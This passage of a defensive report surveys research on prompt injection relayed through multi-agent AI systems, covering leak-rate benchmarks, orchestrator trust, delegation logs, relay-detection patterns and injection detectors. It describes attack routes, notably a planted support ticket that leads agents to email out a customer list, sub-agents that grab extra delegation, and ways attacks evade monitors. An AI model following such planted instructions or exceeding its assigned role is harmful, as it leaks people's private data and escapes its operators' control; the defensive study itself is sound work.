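Naik and colleagues also mixed their most resistant model with their most vulnerable one. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the sub-agents, the system leaked after 6 to 16 queries, depending on the database and the version of the attack. The SQL agent's rewording of the directive hid its intent, so the orchestrator received nothing that looked suspicious. With the models swapped, four of the six combinations produced no leak, and the other two leaked about once in 84 queries and once in 250.

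This test covers only one pair of models, but it is relevant to the common practice of saving money by using a strong model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones for the sub-agents. In such systems, a cheaper model often reads the web pages and tickets. It helps to name the model beside every agent marked "untrusted" on an exposure map, since a better orchestrator may not make up for a weak model reading untrusted content.

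### What a rate of 1 in 500 means

o4-mini leaked once in its 3,000 runs, and it would be tempting to treat that as safe. Naik and colleagues warn that in a company of 100 people, a success rate of 1 in 500 could leak data within five days. The arithmetic holds if each person makes one query a day. Five days then bring 500 queries and, on average, one leak. The chance of at least one leak in *n* queries, each with probability *p*, is

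1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each query has a *p* = 1/500 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in *n* = 500 queries is 63%. It passes 95% after about 1,500 queries, or 15 days at 100 queries a day. Naik and colleagues add that weaker models or larger firms could leak data within minutes. At one leak per six queries, with 100 queries spread over an eight-hour day, the first leak would come after about half an hour.

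These figures assume that every query reads the planted text and comes from someone with access to the private data. If only one query in ten met both conditions, the five days would become fifty. But the attacker does not have to do anything in the meantime, because the planted text stays in the database until somebody removes it.

A model with no recorded leaks might also have a leak rate too low for a test of that size to detect. Even 3,000 failed attempts would be little evidence of how the model would handle a new attack, because all the runs used the same ten attacks and a real attacker can write a new one.

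### Newer models

The five models in OMNI-LEAK date from 2025, and there is much less evidence about relayed injections on later models. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the OMNI-LEAK design with GPT-5.2 and found no leaks in five trials, but every agent used the CaMeL defense, and five failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%. Their 12.9% attack success rate for unprotected systems is more useful. It comes from a benchmark of orchestrators and sub-agents run on five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports an older, higher rate of 28% for attacks that manipulated the orchestrator in a six-agent system.

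General tests of injection against agents cover more models. They show how readily the agent that reads the planted text obeys it, but they do not measure relays. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the security company Gray Swan AI held a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. *LivePI* (2026) tried planted text in several channels, including email, group chats and code repositories. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes attacks on tasks such as legal filings and confidential correspondence.

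| Test | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *LivePI* | 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, legal tasks | 9.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 66.2% (GPT-5.2) |

The rates differ so much partly because the tests count different things. The competition counted every attempt, including the many that people made while working out what would succeed. Its rates are low, but attacks succeeded against all 13 models, 8,648 times in total. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for a defender's own system.

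The differences between channels and tasks may be more useful. In LivePI, planted text in email succeeded in only 2% to 20% of cases, while text in group chats succeeded against all five models. In the legal tasks, directives that changed the recipient of a confidential message worked up to 88.2% of the time with GPT-5.2. They may have worked so well because they made only a small change to something the agent was already about to do. An attacker would want a similar change from a mail agent. A low rate can also mean that a model missed the planted text. Attacks on one open model succeeded 30.9% of the time in the legal tasks, well below the rate for GPT-5.2, because the model's limited context made it miss the text.

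### How orchestrators decide whom to trust

Once a sub-agent has followed an injected instruction, the outcome depends on the orchestrator. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues studied this in AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building systems of agents. They ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, which are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

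In tests by Triedman and colleagues, a user asked a system to open a web page whose planted text imitated an operational message about the task. The orchestrator treated the message as genuine and changed its plan. The systems ran malicious code in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the type of orchestrator. Known injection templates, written for single agents, worked at most 1% of the time. On Crew AI, the only framework where they also tested data theft, 3% to 27% of attempts succeeded from a web page and 23% to 65% from a local file. They think theft succeeded less often than code execution because it took more steps, and that stronger orchestrators completed those steps more reliably.

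Status reports and error messages affect what an orchestrator does next, because it has to know whether a step worked before it can choose another. An arrow on an exposure map therefore needs its marks even if it carries only a free-text status report. In several of these runs, one sub-agent refused to do something harmful and the rest of the system did it anyway, so a refusal in one agent's log is a reason to check what the other agents did next.

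*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tests how current orchestrators choose between sub-agents that disagree. Each orchestrator had four sub-agents, one of which had a private harmful goal. The orchestrator also saw a label for each sub-agent, such as which model it was or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. Some labels were false. The study covers 27,826 valid runs on 16 combinations of model and harness, with eight orchestrator models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

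Even when another sub-agent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator acted on the harmful advice in 72% of cases on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.6% of cases under one harness and 55.4% under another. Kimi K3 did so in 92% of cases, but its runs ended with the least damage of the eight models in the same harness, so it would have ranked as the safest if only final damage had been measured.

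The 72% applies only where a contradiction reached the orchestrator, which was uncommon. When orchestrators could choose how many sub-agents to consult, no evidence against any answer turned up in 73.2% of tasks. Mao and colleagues also gave the harmful sub-agent its goal directly, whereas a real attacker would have to plant a directive that might not work. Their figures therefore cover only the second half of a relay, not the chance of a complete theft.

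False family labels greatly increased how often orchestrators obtained the harmful sub-agent's answer, from 25.9% of tasks with true labels to 74.6%. They had a smaller effect on how often that answer went on to determine what the system did, which rose from 18.1% of tasks to 25.3%.

Consulting all four sub-agents roughly halved the rate at which orchestrators adopted unsafe advice, but the risk spread only five percentage points less often. The timing of corrections mattered more. When all four had answered and a contradiction arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and 56.5% if it came afterwards. Timing matters for data theft because nobody can recall a customer list once it has been sent out.

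Mao and colleagues tested three remedies, all with MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements, though final damage rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Requiring a check before any change to the workspace helped in two harnesses but more than doubled the time per task in one of them. Proving that the labels were genuine did not reduce final damage in any harness. A directive can mislead a sub-agent whose identity is genuine, and the proof may have made the orchestrator more willing to believe a sub-agent that had gone wrong.

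### Planted instructions in the wild

All of these tests start with a planted instruction, so the risk also depends on how often people plant them in practice. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. It looked for phrases typical of injections, used its Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place on its page, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted injections as examples.

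Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and they were crude. The example it shows is a website author's experiment. Google saw little sign of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. It gives no count to go with the 32% rise in malicious cases, so the total could still be very small.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches semi-manually. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. Site operators had written most of these on their own sites, and many were defensive, such as instructions not to reuse personal information or requests designed to expose automated visitors.

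Only 13 of the 15,387 aimed to take data. Nine asked a model to reveal its hidden instructions and four asked for secrets. When 13 models summarised web pages in trials, they complied with planted instructions in at most 8% of cases, and in about 1% or less when the input preserved the structure of the page. Smaller models were the most likely to comply.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports web-based injections observed in the wild, but none of this work shows how often attackers target systems like the support desk. Khodayari and colleagues, like Google, searched for known phrases, so both searches would miss a directive written as an ordinary business request. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and does not include tickets, mailboxes or customer databases, where a directive aimed at a support desk would arrive. Khodayari and colleagues found few data-theft attempts, and say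 these mainly targeted customer-support agents because such agents often have access to user data and internal systems. A company that runs a support agent can search its own ticket archive for known phrases and then read the matches.

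## Recording the delegation chain and flagging unusual patterns

A company that searches its ticket archive may find a planted instruction, but it won't learn from the search whether any agent followed it. Finding out requires tracing an email the mail agent sent back to ticket 4821. That takes a log of the whole chain, and the common agent frameworks don't provide a reliable one by default.

### What the log has to contain

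To connect the email with the ticket, the log entries need an identifier that the software creates when a user makes a request and copies into every entry that follows, whichever agent does the work. Each entry also needs:

- its *parent*, meaning the step that gave the agent its current task;
- the earlier steps whose results were in the agent's context when it acted;
- the exact text of any delegation or reply;
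- the tool and its input values, if the step is a tool call;
- the source the agent read from, or the destination it sent something to;
- the permissions in force, and whose they were.

These are the entries for steps 4 to 7 of the support-desk trace, with the texts shortened. All four have the same chain identifier and list the support employee as the user.

| Step | Parent | Earlier steps in context | Event | Text or input values | Source or destination | Permissions in force |
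|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2, 3 | Ticket agent calls the customer-records tool | All customers | From the customer database | Read tickets and customer records |
| 5 | 2 | 2, 3, 4 | Ticket agent replies | Summary of the complaint, plus a "required follow-up" to send the customer list to X | To the orchestrator | Read tickets and customer records |
| 6 | 1 | 1, 2, 5 | Orchestrator delegates | Send the customer list to X | To the mail agent | Delegate to either sub-agent |
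| 7 | 6 | 6 | Mail agent calls the mail tool | Recipient X, customer list attached | To X, outside the company | Send mail to anyone |

You could not see the relay from the parents alone. Step 6 has step 1 as its parent because the orchestrator was still working on the employee's request, so a chart of parents would show an employee asking for something and an email going out. The column of earlier steps links the email to the ticket. Step 7 depends on step 6, which depends on step 5, and the ticket agent had the ticket's text (the result of step 3) in its context when it wrote step 5.

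This column is imprecise because it lists everything in the agent's context, and an orchestrator that has worked for an hour may have dozens of results there. Labels that follow each piece of data through the chain can narrow the list. The column is still useful without them, because an investigator can search 40 entries by hand but can't trace a link that nobody recorded.

The log also has to record who wrote and who read each file, since agents can pass on a file's name instead of its contents. Recording exact text can turn the log into another store of private data, because a reply may include customer details. For step 4, the software can record the number of records and a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the data, instead of the list itself.

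### Why the agents should not write it

The harness, or whatever program carries messages between the agents, should write every log entry. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ask whether a system stays within its limits when an attacker controls everything its models write. Part of their test is that a hijacked agent must still leave a trail that investigators can attribute. An agent that keeps its own log can't meet this condition, because an injected instruction that makes it fetch the customer list can also make it write a false entry.

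Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked would be a poor source of information about the delegation chain. The mail agent, for example, can't identify the ticket as the origin of its task. But every message and tool call passes through the harness.

The harness does not record what happens inside a tool. If an agent can run code, one call may open several files and contact an outside server, but the log will show only a single entry containing the script. For such agents, the company also needs records from the machine and the network.

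The log should also be *tamper-evident*, meaning that any change to an old entry leaves a sign. A common method is to store a hash of each entry in the next one, so that an altered entry no longer matches its stored hash. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) connects this to Saltzer and Schroeder's old principle that a system that cannot prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably.

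Tallam also explains why a company can't simply use the records of its existing permission system. Such systems usually check one request from one caller, so when a request passes from user to orchestrator to mail agent, they identify only the most recent member of the chain. In step 7, that is the mail agent, which is allowed to send mail.

### What common frameworks leave out

Dantuluri and Sundi compared three frameworks and one standard against eight requirements, two of which concern records. Every agent's authority must be traceable through each delegation to a person who granted it, and a complete, tamper-evident log must link every privileged action to a delegation chain.

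LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks, met none of the eight by default. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules did somewhat better. Dantuluri and Sundi give the rules partial credit for traceable authority, but note that they do not cover chains from one agent to another. They are inconsistent about the log, marking it as missing from the protocol in one table and giving partial credit for it in another.

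They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the protocol's specification. Both also work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills the gap they describe. The requirement for the log is also strict, so a framework could keep a detailed trace for debugging and still fail because a developer could edit it. The finding therefore means that developers who want a log like the one above have to build or buy it, not that these frameworks record nothing.

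Recording the delegation chain need not slow the agents down. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools, checks each call and adds its delegation chain to a tamper-evident log. A check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, though they have not yet tested the broker with a live model.

Even a perfect record of authority would not expose the theft by itself. An investigator who traced the email in step 7 back through the delegations would reach the support employee, whose request did start the work that led to it. The record shows who allowed the action, but to find out who wanted it, the investigator also needs the sources that the agents read.

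### Patterns that fit a relay

Once the entries are linked, software can search them for sequences that a relay would produce. Most permission systems can't do this because they evaluate each request separately. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and then sends something outside the company. Each action may be fine on its own, but a company may want to forbid the second after the first.

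| Pattern | In the support desk | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents work together for the first time | A result from the ticket agent leads to a job for the mail agent | A new feature, or a rare kind of request |
| A private read falls between an untrusted read and a delegation | Steps 3, 4 and 6 | The ticket agent looked up the customer who complained |
| A read is far larger than usual for the task | The whole customer list for one late parcel | A monthly report |
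| Data goes to a destination that the system has never used | Address X | A new customer |
| One agent begins to receive every request | The orchestrator consults the ticket agent about payments | The company gave the agent more duties |

The first pattern needs care when everything goes through an orchestrator. The orchestrator and the mail agent probably work together every day, so that pairing is not suspicious. The pair to check is the ticket agent and the mail agent, which never exchange a message. Software can find this pair in the column of earlier steps by checking whose results the orchestrator had in its context when it delegated. In the ServiceNow case, where one agent recruited another, the pairing would have been direct.

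The private read in the middle most closely matches how the theft works, but it probably also produces the most false alarms, so it is more useful when combined with the size of the read. None of these patterns proves that an agent was following an outsider's instruction, and a patient attacker who asked for one customer's record per ticket would trigger few of them.

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds several signs that appear only over a sequence of messages, including sudden bursts of activity, agents that join and leave in unusual ways, repeated probing for personal information, and excessive access to an agent's manifest. These signs matter most on platforms where agents can find each other.

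### Graph-based detection

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, turn this kind of log into a graph that resembles an exposure map. Agents and tools are nodes, and messages and tool calls are edges. Before the system runs, their monitor draws every connection that the design allows. During a run it draws what the agents do, using traces that it collects with OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for recording what software does while it runs. It then checks three things:

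- **Nodes.** Does each agent or tool keep to its role? A ticket agent that reads the whole customer list for one complaint does not.
- **Edges.** Does a message contain an injected instruction, or change a task without the authority to do so? The follow-up item in step 5 is a case of this.
- **Paths.** Does a sequence of steps match a known attack route, even if each step looks harmless?

Ordinary rules check permissions, and language models evaluate the rest. If a path matches a known route but nothing on it has raised an alarm, the monitor re-examines every node and edge on it at a more sensitive setting. If it still finds nothing, it passes the case to a person.

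A language model drafts the list of attack routes from the agents' roles and tools, and security staff correct it. He et al. considered a simpler rule, suspecting every path the model had not predicted, but rejected it because it would cause too many false positives. An alarm on every first pairing of agents would have the same problem.

Their evaluation has two case studies. One is an email assistant with separate agents for classifying, summarising and replying to messages. In the first attack on it, a planted email got the assistant to send a reply that its owner had not authorised. The attack followed the same route through the agents as a normal automatic reply, so the monitor could not detect it from the path. It detected the attack from the instructions in the email and the unauthorised recipient. The support desk has the same difficulty, since a legitimate request to summarise a ticket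 and answer the customer also passes from the ticket agent through the orchestrator to the mail agent.

The other case used Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. A planted file led the orchestrator to have a script run, and the script uploaded a local file to an outside server. The planted file imitated the agents' message log and included a fake user approval of the script. In a log that strings messages together as plain text, that approval would look like any other line. If the harness records the source of each text in a separate field, it is clear that the approval came from a file.

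The monitor detected the attacks in both cases, but He and colleagues report no miss rate or false positive rate, so its performance over a month of ordinary work is unknown. They acknowledge that it depends on the quality of its policies. The monitor is also a language model that reads untrusted content, so an attacker can try to mislead it too.

### When one agent takes over the delegating

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Show-Up Attack*, studied sub-agents that try to get themselves into work outside their assignment. Such an agent might belong to an outside company, such as the maker of a shopping or payment app that a phone's assistant calls on. They ran 188 tasks on a system with an orchestrator and nine sub-agents, and specified which agents each task needed. Sending Bob a message, for example, needs the messaging agent but not the payment agent.

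The malicious sub-agent tried to persuade the orchestrator, during one task within its assigned role, that it should have a larger role. In the standard test, ordinary tasks followed with no further attack messages. An attack succeeded if the malicious agent took part in a task that did not need it, for example by giving advice or approval. In the more serious form, the orchestrator gave it the entire task, and it passed the work to the right agent, collected the result and reported back.

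With the same attacker model, attacks succeeded about a third of the time when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the orchestrator. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the orchestrator, the success rate was 73% for attacks that used only the malicious agent's own messages and 67% for those that also drew on other agents. The highest rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in any setting was 93%. Users would often not have noticed the attacks. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the orchestrator, attacks succeeded more than half the time, while the share of tasks completed correctly fell by only three percentage points. Instructions in the orchestrator's prompt and limits on communication did not consistently reduce the risk.

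To score the attacks, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the trace showed the malicious agent on the delegation path or in contact with the orchestrator before it delegated. A language model then judged whether the agent had influenced the decision. A defender whose logs link the whole delegation chain can run the same trace check. Knowing which agents a task needs is harder. The researchers determined this by running every task without an attack and reviewing the result by hand, which is impractical for a company to do for each request. A company can instead count the share of requests in which each agent appears. An agent whose share rises from a tenth to nearly all within a week should be reviewed.

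In the study, the attacker controlled the sub-agent from the start, so the results don't show that a planted ticket could give an attacker control of a company's own ticket agent. If it could, the ticket agent would end up with private data from requests unrelated to tickets.

### Fourteen attacks and four defences

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* compares monitoring with other defences on a single system of six agents that analysed financial documents. The agents were an orchestrator and one each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The study tested 14 attack vectors, or ways to get an instruction to an agent, with 50 planted texts each. An attack succeeded if the target did something outside its permitted scope, which is a broader criterion than data theft.

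The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and the study reports the highest rate among the three for each vector. Rates for single vectors ranged from 16%, for user input that redefined the task, to 48%, for instructions in retrieved documents. Four of the six agents went outside their scope in at least one attack, although their prompts included instructions to refuse unauthorised requests.

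The study then added four defences, separately and together:

| Defence | User input (3 vectors) | Tool output (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Manipulation of the orchestrator (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering or leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
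| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The anomaly detector follows the approach of He and colleagues. It compares messages with a graph of permitted flows and flags unexpected recipients, volumes, content or sequences. It did well against manipulation of the orchestrator, such as sending tasks to the wrong agent. The paper's 84% detection figure for these attempts is the proportional fall in their success rate, from 28% to 4.5%. The detector prevented less than a quarter of the successful attacks that used instructions in messages between agents, which are the closest match to the support desk. That fits the email assistant, where the attack took a normal route and only the content was wrong.

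The paper gives no false positive rate for the anomaly detector. Its only such figure, 2.3%, is for the classifier that checks text at each agent's boundary. The anomaly detector runs in the background while the agents carry on, so it doesn't add to the 225-millisecond delay that the other defences cause in a 4.8-second workflow. But this means its alarm may come after the stolen data has been emailed out, when it is useful mainly to investigators.

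The paper states that the four defences together cut overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first figure is an average of the four categories, weighted by their numbers of vectors. The same calculation for the last row of the table gives a lower result than the one stated:

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The paper doesn't explain the difference. It is small, and the stated figure is the less favourable one, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the decimals. The more important limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the planted texts were a fixed set. Attackers who adapt to the defences may do better, and earlier work cited in the paper found success rates above 85% for such attackers.

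### What a signature proves

The most striking result in the table is the fall from 31% to 2.8% with message signing. Each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agent that sent it, the task it came from and the earlier contributors. Receiving agents set unsigned messages aside. According to *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, this works because attackers cannot forge a valid signature for an injected instruction.

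In the support desk example, the attack would not need to forge a signature. The ticket agent reads the injected directive, obeys it and writes its reply, which the software signs with the ticket agent's key, as it does everything that agent sends. The orchestrator verifies the signature and writes its delegation, which the mail agent verifies in turn. Every message in the theft has a valid signature, including those from the hijacked agent.

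A signature protects against someone who inserts or alters messages in the channel. It also exposes text in a ticket made to look like a message from the orchestrator, as long as software, not the model, checks the signature. Investigators can later use it to show which agent sent each message.

The paper's claims about signing don't explain why the rate fell as low as 2.8%. The paper claims that signing prevents three of the four vectors in this category. The fourth, in which an agent's long replies push the receiver's own instructions out of its context, succeeded 28% of the time, and the paper gives no reason why a signature would stop it. If signing had blocked the other three completely and had no effect on this one, the average would be 7%. One possible explanation is that the test placed the planted messages directly in the channel without a valid key, so receivers rejected them all.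 That would measure protection against forged messages, which are a real but different threat. Mao and colleagues' result with identity labels fits this explanation, since proof that the labels were genuine did not reduce the final damage.

A defender should therefore sign messages for the log but expect little protection against relayed instructions. The record of earlier contributors that travels with the signature may be more useful, because if it lists the ticket, the orchestrator's software could flag the follow-up item as suspicious.

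### Chains that run over several sessions

When an instruction saved in an agent's note resurfaces weeks later, it gets a new chain identifier, so nothing links it to the original chain. The software should store the current chain's identifier with anything an agent saves beyond the session, and copy that identifier into the log when another agent reads the item.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests whether a language model can find attacks spread over many sessions. Its benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, each of a different type, and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless scenarios are ordinary work. The other half resemble attacks but break no rules, such as a long run of routine approvals that ends with another request for approval.

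Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the scenarios in three ways: one session at a time, the whole log at once, or a selection of at most 50 messages. To make the selection, the software turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from examples of acceptable requests. It kept the farthest messages and merged similar ones when the selection was full. A second model then reworded the attack sessions to look like legitimate work, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated all three readings.

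| What the model read | Attacks caught before rewording | Attacks caught after rewording | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| At most 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

On the reworded scenarios, the model did no better reading the whole log than reading one session at a time. In six of them, it flagged a session when it read that session alone but flagged nothing when it read the whole log. Azarafrooz attributes the losses to the many harmless messages around the few that matter. The model did not run out of space, since the longest log took up only about 15% of its context.

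One of the 26 types, *sub-agent delegation laundering*, is close to a relay. Its single scenario has 23 sessions, three of which contain part of the attack. All three readers caught the attack in its original wording and missed it after the rewording. One scenario is weak evidence, and Azarafrooz warns that the whole benchmark is too small for precise comparisons and that every model in it comes from one company.

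The readers also received only the text of users' messages, without the parents, delegations and permissions that a defender could provide, so their failure is little evidence of how they would do with a log that has those fields. The rewording had to keep web addresses, file paths and tool names intact because the attack depended on them. A plain search for an outside address that appears in several unrelated sessions might therefore find such a chain whatever the wording, though the benchmark did not test this.

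A model that reads logs is exposed to injection because the logs contain text that outsiders wrote in tickets and emails. Some of the benchmark's attacks include text addressed to the model, such as a later message claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised exercise. If the model withdraws its alert because of such text, the benchmark counts the attack as missed. A company using such a model should give it no tools that can send anything out, and should check claims of authorisation against its own records.

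## Checking the text that enters and passes between agents

A detector that reads ticket 4821 before the ticket agent does can raise an alarm at step 3, before any agent has done anything wrong. An anomaly detector's alarm may come too late, because later checks have little time. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models and found that hijacked agents made the attacker's tool call on their next step in 89% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

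### Four kinds of detector

| Kind | Input | Output | Cost per text | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The words and characters | Match or no match | Almost nothing | Anywhere the harness handles text |
| Trained classifier | The text, often in pieces of 512 tokens | A score | One run of a small model | Between a tool and the agent |
| Language-model judge | The text, a written question and sometimes the user's request | A verdict, sometimes with reasons | About a second | Usually behind a cheaper filter |
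| Probe | The agent's own activations as it processes the text | A score | Almost nothing | Inside the model, before it writes its next step |

Detectors that need little compute can check all the text, and a judge model can then review whatever they flag. A probe needs little extra compute because it uses activations that the model already computes.

Detectors also differ in what happens after they flag text. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up in which Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, scores every new tool result, and the software replaces any flagged result with a short notice. At the support desk, a false alarm would then leave the ticket agent with no ticket to read. Anthropic uses a probe on tool results in Claude Code. A flagged result still reaches the agent, with an added warning to treat it as suspect and follow the user's request. A false alarm does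 less harm this way, but a hijacked agent may ignore the warning.

### Signs of a relay in the text

General injection detectors look for text meant to change a model's behaviour. Injected instructions that one agent relays to another have more specific signs, most of which are easier to see in the ticket than in the ticket agent's reply.

| Sign | Step 3: the ticket | Step 5: the ticket agent's reply |
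|---|---|---|
| Text addressed to an assistant | Likely, and odd, because customers write to people | Gone, because the ticket agent is now writing to the orchestrator |
| The name of another agent or tool | Not needed for the attack, but very odd if present | Normal between agents |
| A destination | Address X | Address X |
| A condition that blocks the task until something is sent | Possible, such as a claim that nobody can close the complaint before the list goes out | The word "required" |
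| An instruction where only data was expected | Weak, because tickets are full of requests | The follow-up item, when the user wanted only a summary |

The destination is the most useful of these, because it has to reach the mail agent unchanged. An address alone is weak evidence, since customers often put their own in a ticket. But software can check whether an address in the reply came from the ticket, and whether it matches the customer's record or anything in the user's request. Address X matches neither.

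### Pattern rules and seven borrowed techniques

Pattern rules do well on blunt attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the rules of his open-source tool prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks. The rules caught 63% overall, but the rate varied by type of attack. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions and about 99% of those that tried to extract data, which often contained a web address or account number. They caught an average of about 37% of subtler injections, which were phrased like ordinary requests.

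The paper, first published in April 2026 and revised in July, proposes seven more techniques from other fields. Some have much more evidence than others.

| Technique | What it looks for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence alignment | Wording close to a known attack, allowing for synonyms and filler words | Measured on six datasets |
| Style breaks | A sudden change of writing style within a document | Measured on six datasets, then on new documents |
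| Probing tracker | One source whose texts keep scoring just below the threshold | One scripted test |
| Decoy tools | Any mention of, or call to, a tool that has no legitimate use | Unit tests only |
| Prediction-market scoring | A combined verdict that gives more weight to detectors with a good record | Proposed |
| Perplexity analysis | Sudden jumps in how predictable the words are | Proposed |
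| Taint tracking | Tool calls whose inputs come from untrusted text | Proposed |

Sequence alignment raised the number of attacks caught on one public dataset from 1 to 14 out of 60, without adding false alarms there. On 339 harmless prompts chosen to resemble attacks, it raised false alarms from 3 to 13.

A detector's score can depend heavily on who wrote the test. The style detector caught all 30 attacks in documents that Munirathinam had built with it in mind. In a second set, where the planted sentences matched the tone of the business documents around them, it caught none of the 30 attacks and flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. All the rules and detectors together, without prompt-shield's trained classifier, caught 22 of those 30 attacks, including all six attempts to take data. Six cases are too few to rely on, and software had filled in the documents from templates.

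All these figures come from the tool's own developer. Munirathinam also found that an attacker who had read the source code could get past either of the first two detectors when that detector was used alone.

Decoy tools would not help against ticket 4821, because the theft needs only real tools. They are more useful against an attacker who is exploring what the agents can do. The probing tracker also helps against this kind of attacker, for example one who files a dozen tickets to find out which wording gets through.

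### Classifiers and judges on tool results

A classifier's published score may be a poor guide to how well it will work inside an agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on the output of tools. To get harmless examples, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without running any model. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and messaging, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu then planted attacks in the data and replayed the calls. A third test, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers about code.

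The detection rates below are for a threshold at which a detector flags 1% of harmless texts. The second column instead uses each detector's default threshold, and counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's tool results.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
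| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and nearly useless on AgentDojo. Its published training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. It had also been trained on most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught those sentences inside tool results no more often than sentences it hadn't been trained on. Horizon-Labs's training data had no known overlap with any of the three tests, but it did include tool results with planted instructions. Liu concludes that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data.

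False alarms were more predictable, since a detector that flagged many harmless results on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other. Its false alarm rate on ordinary prose was a poor predictor of this, though. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results. The τ-bench column is probably the closest match for a support desk, although Liu planted the attacks in product names rather than customers' messages. He also calls the detection rates upper bounds, because a real attacker could adapt to the detector.

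Liu's two language-model judges, which were given the user's request, caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks at the same false positive rate. The best small classifiers caught more and cost much less per text. A judge's results also depend on how the developer words the question. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), detection rates for indirect injection ranged from 11% to 93% across four wordings. The wording with the highest rate also flagged 91% of harmless emails from BIPIA, which makes it unusable in practice.

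### Six defences in a tool-using agent

In an evaluation published in April 2026, Zhu and colleagues ran agents through 576 banking scenarios, which combined 16 user tasks with nine attack goals and four types of injection. Without any defence, attacks hijacked the agents in 82% to 100% of scenarios.

They report results for six defences on three of the models. Two of the defences, a keyword filter and a language-model judge, are detectors of the kinds described above. The others changed the prompt or the outside text, for example by marking the text as untrusted or repeating the user's task after it. Of the 18 combinations of model and defence, 14 had a higher hijack rate than the undefended model, three had the same rate and one had a rate half a percentage point lower. Some of the increases are small enough to be chance, but the results show little sign of any benefit. The models were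 fairly small, and several were years old, so a filter may do more for an agent that already resists most attacks.

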